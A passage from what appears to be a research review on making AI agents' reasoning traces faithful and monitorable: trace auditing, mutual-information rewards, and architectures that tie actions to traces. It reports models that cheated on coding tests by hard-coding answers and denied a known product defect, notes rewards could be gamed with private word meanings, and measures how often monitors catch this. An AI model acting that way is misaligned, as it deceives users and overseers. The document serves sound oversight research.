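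Interventions can also become proxies if researchers put them into the reward. Mendi and Bent, for example, gave a bonus for decisions that changed when they cut the trace short, but the bonus failed. The best evidence about faithfulness comes from a test that played no part in training.

### Auditing a trace before acting

An agent can also check its reasoning each time it acts, without further training. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, SAVER. The agent first writes several candidate traces under different instructions, such as to begin from assumptions or from evidence. A program then selects a varied subset, so that the selected traces are less likely to share the same mistake.

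An auditor then checks each selected trace step by step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions. For each fault, it records the step where it occurs and a condition that a repair must meet. The agent edits only the faulty steps, and the auditor repeats the check until it finds no more faults. Finally, the agent picks one of the repaired traces and commits to it before acting or saving anything to memory.

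Yuan and colleagues define a step as unfaithful if the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence don't support it well enough. A trace's unfaithfulness is the share of its steps that are unfaithful, so a ten-step trace with two such steps scores 0.2. This definition covers only whether the reasoning is sound, so a trace can score 0 even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

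In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an agent correctly answers a question with "Animorphs", the name of a series of children's books. Its trace relies on an unverified hunch that a phrase in the question recalls one of the books, which presupposes the answer. Yuan and colleagues count this as unfaithful reasoning. But if the model did get the answer from a hunch, the trace is accurate. An auditor that replaces the hunch with a well-supported argument improves the argument but may make the trace a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

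The repaired trace could become the real basis of the action if the agent decides again after the audit and relies on the new text. Overwriting or swapping the repaired traces would test whether the agent relies on them. Auditing can stop an unsupported belief from spreading through an agent's memory, but without such a test it can't show that the agent acts for the reasons it has written.

Yuan and colleagues report that faithfulness, as they define it, improved on six sets of questions and claims. Accuracy also improved over ordinary reasoning, and with the larger Llama model, exact answers on HotpotQA rose from 38.3% to 43.7%. A debate among several copies of a model reached 43.1%. Both methods consider several candidates, so doing that may account for much of the gain in accuracy.

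### Rewarding informative traces

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tries to reward the link between trace and output without a judge. Its objective is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output when the prompt is already known.

The method fits easily into GRPO. For each output in a group, the program asks how probable it is after its own trace and after the group's other traces. The reward for rollout i is

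r_i = (1 / L_i) · [log P(a_i | o, z_i) − log((1/n) · Σ_k P(a_i | o, z_k))]

Here n is the number of rollouts and L_i is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after a typical trace for the same prompt.

Suppose policy A writes "locked" in two of four rollouts and "open" in the other two, and acts on what it wrote. It fetches the key with probability 0.95 after "locked" and 0.10 after "open", so the average is 0.525. If we treat the action as a single token, a rollout in which A writes "locked" and fetches the key gets a reward of log(0.95 / 0.525) ≈ 0.59. Policy B fetches the key with probability 0.95 after either word, so the same rollout gets log(0.95 / 0.95) = 0. This reward can therefore differ between two policies that might score the same on a check for agreement.

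This reward does not depend on whether the trace is true. If policy A writes "open" and leaves the key, it receives log(0.90 / 0.475) ≈ 0.64, even if the door is locked.

The researchers also treated all rewards in the top quarter of a group as equal, which leaves no incentive to make good traces even better, because the least informative traces matter most for oversight. They added a penalty for changing what the model does after a given trace, compared with the original model. Without this penalty, a model could become more predictable by giving ordinary words private meanings. The information reward updates only the trace tokens and the penalty updates only the output tokens, similar to the separation in GTR.

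This arrangement can find traces that already affect the output and make them more common. It is much less able to make a policy use text that it ignores, because every trace from a pure policy B gets the same reward of zero.

The researchers first tested the method on models whose traces had become uninformative in various ways. In the model that had learned to write shorter traces, it recovered 56% of the lost rating on the science questions while keeping 80% of the token savings. Results for three other models appear below. In each case, a separate language model read the trace and tried to detect or predict bad behavior.

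| Model and measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding model: programs that passed the visible tests by cheating | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding model: other programs that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer-support model: denied a known product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer-support model: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
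| Small DeepSeek model: balanced accuracy of predicting an unsafe response | 63.8% | 74.6% |

The small DeepSeek model had not lost any monitorability beforehand, so the method can do more than restore what was lost. Longer traces don't explain the gains. Rewarding the coding model simply for writing more produced traces of the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

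The coding model also cheated less, even though the objective doesn't mention cheating. In an experiment to find out why, one version of the model wrote programs from the other version's traces. The improvement came mainly from the new traces, which the old version could already turn into correct programs. Changing which version wrote the program from a given trace made little difference. This is good evidence that the coding model's output depends on its trace.

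The direct evidence on faithfulness is more mixed. After training, cutting the trace short had a larger effect on the outcome in the coding and customer-support tasks, and a language model judged that traces and outputs agreed more often. Before training, the coding model's trace often described a general solution while its program hard-coded the answers to the tests. In the safety tests, the traces had no more influence on the outcome than before training. On the science questions, the share of the undamaged model's traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference well within the uncertainty of both figures.

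In the driving study, Foutter and colleagues used a related reward, which rewarded one policy for traces that predict the answer. Full consistency fell to 25.0%, below the level after imitation alone, and even the fit between maneuver and path got worse. This shows that rewarding predictive text doesn't reliably produce consistent text, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two rewards differ in their details.

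Mutual information can also rise while the stated reason stays false. A car would still earn a high reward if its actions always matched its trace, even if the trace gave a tree as the reason when the car was copying the vehicle ahead.

All these experiments use a single trace followed by a single output. An agent's later observations depend on its earlier actions, so scoring every alternative trace over many turns takes much more computation. The multi-turn case is left for future work.

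### Letting the action see only the trace

A developer could also guarantee dependence through the design of the policy. If the part that chooses the action receives the trace and nothing else, then

P(a | o, z) = P(a | z)

and policy B becomes impossible. The prompt can affect the action only through the text, so swapping in another trace always gives the action that belongs to the new trace.

The action would then depend on the text, but the reason given in the text could still be false. The part that writes the trace receives the whole scene, so it could recommend a lane change because of the swerving vehicle but mention only the tree. Foutter and colleagues' definition is stricter because it also divides the text into stages. The stage that justifies the maneuver would receive only the description, and the stage that picks the maneuver would receive only the justification. A vehicle omitted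 from the description could then influence the path only if it affected the description's wording in some less obvious way.

Foutter and colleagues use this structure as a definition but don't build it. Their planner still has access to the camera images when it produces the path. It needs them in practice because a decision such as "yield and keep to the lane" doesn't specify where the lane bends. If the policy could choose among ten decisions about speed and ten about steering, a path module that received only the final decision would have just 100 possible inputs to cover every road in the world.

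The text could include exact distances and curves, but that would make it long and hard to read. A compromise might be to give the path module a map that shows the lanes but no vehicles or obstacles. The car could then follow the road without help from the text, but it could avoid a tree only if the text mentioned it.

Making the car act only on its own description would also remove a safeguard. In the hazard test, the critic's policy produced a path that was appropriate to the hazard in about 21 scenes, but an appropriate trace in only about 12. Some of the correct reactions evidently came directly from the images, and the car would lose these. It would be more faithful but less safe unless its descriptions also improved.
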